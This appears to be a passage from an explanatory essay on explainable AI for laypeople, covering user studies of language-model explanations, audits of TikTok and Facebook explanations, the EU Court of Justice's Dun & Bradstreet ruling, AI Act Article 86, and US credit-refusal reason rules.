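*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports the strongest result in favour of written explanations. In the study, 20 volunteers judged how far to trust something in 12 cases. Their accuracy rose by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent when they had a language model's step-by-step explanations. But if the explanations included the model's conclusion, the volunteers could have improved by copying it, without understanding the model.

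In a conversation, unlike a fixed paragraph, people can ask about whatever they didn't follow. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chat interface for explanations with a dashboard. The chat interface led to better understanding and more trust, but people relied too much on the AI with both interfaces, especially when a language model powered the chat. The researchers suspect the illusion of explanatory depth is the cause, an interpretation that would also fit the rise in confidence among Hong and Roth's participants.

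Plain language seems to spare laypeople the work of decoding an explanation's format. But it doesn't show whether the explanation accurately describes the model, and fluent prose may make readers less likely to ask. Sources don't fully solve this problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust when they barely supported the claim.

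Chat interfaces could instead warn people about conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, which is the aim of *Explanation Navigator* (2026). They could also answer questions by running the model. If the loan applicant asks what would happen with 1,000 less debt, a chatbot connected to the bank's model can test the altered application. A chatbot that has only her Shapley values would have to guess, though its answer could be just as fluent.

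## Explanations in use and in law

Researchers chose the explanations in almost all of these experiments. Outside the laboratory, the organisation that runs the system usually decides whether people get an explanation and what it contains, within any legal limits.

### Who used explanation tools at work

When researchers first studied how organisations used explanation methods, few explanations reached the public. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. They found that organisations mostly used explanations of single outputs to help machine-learning engineers check a model before release. Of the eight uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served domain experts (loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators), and none served the people affected, such as borrowers,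 insured drivers and users whose posts moderators removed.

One company used Shapley values to explain credit models to banks. A bank's support staff could then tell a customer something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", though the company did not yet show customers the explanations directly. Percentages leave out even more than a SHAP chart does. An applicant who was given "income 60 percent, job history 40 percent" could not tell whether those features had moved her score by 0.50 or by 0.05.

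Another organisation wanted to show drivers which earlier customers had most influenced their insurance premium. The influence functions used to identify these customers took too long to compute and often picked out highly unusual drivers who affected everyone's price. Other organisations withheld explanations because they conflicted with domain experts' beliefs or might let someone reconstruct private data from the model.

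The clearest deep learning case came from a company that analysed drivers' facial expressions on video. Heatmaps showed its engineers that a detector for raised cheeks was focusing on the mouth, probably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The credit models mostly used tabular data, and Rudin argued that simpler models often do as well on such data.

There is little newer evidence. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers and product owners at news organisations, still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that engineers use these tools mainly for debugging. The citation shows that researchers still repeat the claim, but it is not a new count of how the tools are used. Bhatt and colleagues' interviews also predate today's chatbots, which can be asked to explain their answers, and missed some explanations that already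 existed, such as the reasons Facebook had attached to its adverts since 2014.

### What platforms tell the public

TikTok gives users reasons for recommending a video. In an announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, the company says it ranks videos by a combination of factors based on the user's activity. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to check the reasons TikTok gave. Because they controlled the accounts, they could compare those reasons with what each account had done.

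TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as one reason for recommending 34 percent of the videos it showed to one of the researchers' accounts, although that account had never commented on anything. The researchers found many other reasons that did not match what their accounts had done. The 34 percent covers only one false reason on one account, so it is not TikTok's overall error rate.

An audit of this kind is better at catching false reasons than at confirming true ones. If TikTok says it recommended a cooking video because the account had commented on others, the account's history may show those comments, but the ranking may have depended on how long the account watched. A generic reason such as "This video is popular in your country" may be true of thousands of videos the user never sees. To find out whether commenting matters, an auditor could run two accounts with the same history,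 let only one of them comment, and compare what TikTok shows them.

The result may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce and did not stay valid for long. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited users' controls instead of explanations. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to avoid a topic, but TikTok puts the option where users are unlikely to look for it. Once accounts stopped using it, the topic took over many of their feeds again. So even users who know exactly why a video appeared might struggle to change what they see next.

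Explanations of adverts can be true but uninformative. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) asked 201 Facebook users in early 2024 to share the adverts they saw, along with the explanations under "Why am I seeing this ad?", in three rounds about a week apart. Most explanations for local adverts named no specific location. An advert for a gym in a user's town, for example, might come with the explanation that the advertiser wanted to reach people in her country.

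Part of the explanation lists the criteria the advertiser chose. Advertisers used to pick an age group, a place or an interest, but Meta, Facebook's owner, now lets them leave much of that choice to a model. The model uses people's browsing, their past responses to adverts and the behaviour of similar users. The list of the advertiser's choices can then be accurate but almost empty. Castleman and Korolova suspect that this shift made the explanations uninformative, and at one point write that their results validate the idea. But they collected no explanations from before the shift, and they cite research from 2018 that had already found Facebook's explanations incomplete.

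Neither audit of explanations had access to the platform's models, so neither can show what part deep learning played in choosing a video or an advert.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Courts and legislators have also had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation for a layperson. Their decisions set out what organisations must explain to people, but aren't evidence of what people understand.

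The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the judgment, a mobile operator refused a woman identified as CK a phone contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment.

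In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

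The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and that a complicated calculation does not release a company from the duty to explain it.

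The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, like the one in the bank's letter. The Court left the decision to the national court, so one such sentence may not always satisfy the law.

The Court's standard resembles the two conditions that Baer and colleagues set for an explanation. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires that the person can learn from it. The Court's purpose is narrower than understanding the model. It wants people to be able to express their view and contest the decision, which does not require them to predict the next customer's score.

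But the Court did not say how to test whether an explanation is intelligible. Many participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment misread counterfactuals, so many readers could misunderstand a company's explanation even if it took a form the Court had suggested.

The score in this case seems to have been much simpler than a neural network. The judgment does not mention deep learning, and the factors, values and ranges in the expert's list could fit in a table of points, which a neural network does not have. The Court's suggestion about different data is easier to apply to a network, because a company can run the model again with altered inputs.

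#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that an organisation bases on an AI system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer reads the score and then decides. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

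A bank might answer that the network's score was one of two criteria, and that the score and her debt were the main elements of its decision. The wording does not expressly require the bank to explain how the network arrived at the score, although courts may interpret "meaningful" to require more.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date of application, but that copy predates the Digital Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in summer 2026 that postponed parts of the rules for high-risk systems. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's remaining provisions still apply from 2 August unless the Omnibus postponed them. Article 86 has therefore probably applied for about two months, but this depends on the amended text. Even if it does apply, the delay to other high-risk rules could make it harder to use at first.

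### Refused credit in the United States

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days (America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

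Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

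The bank's imaginary letter contained more than this, because it gave an amount of debt that would have changed the result. A bare list of factors, like the bar chart that Xuan and colleagues tested, leaves readers to guess the direction of each effect.

The commentary accepts more than one method for picking the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the points are as follows:

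| | Debt | Job history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 12 |
| Average of those who just passed | 18 | 16 |
| Average of all applicants | 19 | 24 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 8 points short on debt and 4 on job history, so debt comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 9 points short on debt and 12 on job history, so job history comes first. A letter with both reasons would avoid the problem here. But if the lender scores twenty factors and lists only four, the comparison group can affect which four she is told about. The baseline of a SHAP chart creates the same difficulty. The lender need not say in the letter which group it used.

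Both methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. If so, SHAP with all applicants as the baseline ranks the factors in the same order as the second method. In a neural network, the effect of debt may depend on income, so there are no separate points to compare. The lender may use any method with substantially similar results, but it is unclear what counts as substantially similar for such a network.

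The CFPB had directly addressed lenders that use complex algorithms in two circulars. In one, it said that lenders may not tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons do not accurately reflect why they refused credit. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the regulator's advice about AI but left the law and the regulation in place.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. None of the three major changes it lists concerns the duty to give reasons, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still includes notices of refusal among the regulation's topics. However, the CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for neutral rules with unequal effects. An applicant who learned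 that her postcode had counted against her, and that it stood in for her ethnicity, would have weaker grounds for complaint under the Act unless she could show that the lender meant to discriminate.

### Relying on people who can check the system

Laypeople may not need to understand a neural network if someone they can trust has checked it. The law already relies partly on such checks. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. Bhatt and colleagues report that internal reviewers in US finance test models before release to comply with banking rules. They check whether the model is sound, whether small changes to the input cause unexpectedly large changes in the output,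 and whether past predictions came true. Burlingham reports in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that US banking agencies have since revised their guidance on such reviews to make it more flexible.

The simplest form of the proposal assumes that experts understand the system, but they do not fully understand large neural networks. An auditor can still run the model thousands of times and compare its decisions with what happened afterwards, which the loan applicant cannot do. Similarly, doctors know from trials that some drugs work, even though they do not know exactly how.

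#### What an auditor has to establish

An auditor has to know that the model being tested is the one that makes the decisions. CK received a score that did not match the assessment used to refuse her, and an auditor who examined only the system that produced that score would have missed the problem. Outside audits avoid this risk because they test the live platform, but they cannot change one input while keeping everything else the same, as someone with access to the model can.

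It also takes many cases to support a reassuring claim. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 loan applications at random and changes only the applicant's ethnicity, and the bank's decision stays the same every time. If ethnicity decided a share p of all applications, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5 percent when p is 0.003. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that ethnicity decides no more than about 0.3 percent of cases. At a bank with 100,000 applications a year, that still leaves room for about 300 people. And if the model receives no data on ethnicity, the test is worthless, because changing the entry can't affect the output. The auditor then has to look at postcodes and other stand-ins, and at how often the bank refuses people from each group.

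Finally, the result has to hold for as long as people rely on it. The TikTok audits show how quickly a result can become outdated on a platform that keeps changing. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, by a team behind one of the replications, argues for continuous audits across several platforms, with simulated users that behave more like real ones. A bank that retrains its network every few months would also need repeated audits.

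#### Judging the auditor

A layperson can't judge an auditor by how convincing the report is, just as she can't judge a chatbot's explanation of itself by how fluent it is. She can ask who appointed and paid the auditors, whether they could run the real model, which version they tested and when, and whether an independent team got the same result. She also needs to know whether anyone has to act on a bad finding.

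No arrangement described here does well on all of these. A bank's internal reviewers have access, but they work for the bank. The academics who audited TikTok were outsiders, but they saw only what the platform showed their accounts. Even a failed replication is hard to interpret, because the original audit may have been careless or the platform may have changed since. Working out which happened takes some of the expertise that laypeople hoped not to need.

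In CK's case, relying on institutions had mixed results. The data protection authority sided with her, and so did the court in 2019. But the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligations, although the agency had given her nothing new. The judges in Vienna then needed their own expert, and the Court of Justice answered their questions more than five years after the 2019 ruling, which is longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract.

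An audit also can't replace an explanation to the person affected. An auditor who tests the bank's network on thousands of files may find that it treats applicants from some postcodes unfairly, but will not notice an error in one applicant's file, like the closed credit card.
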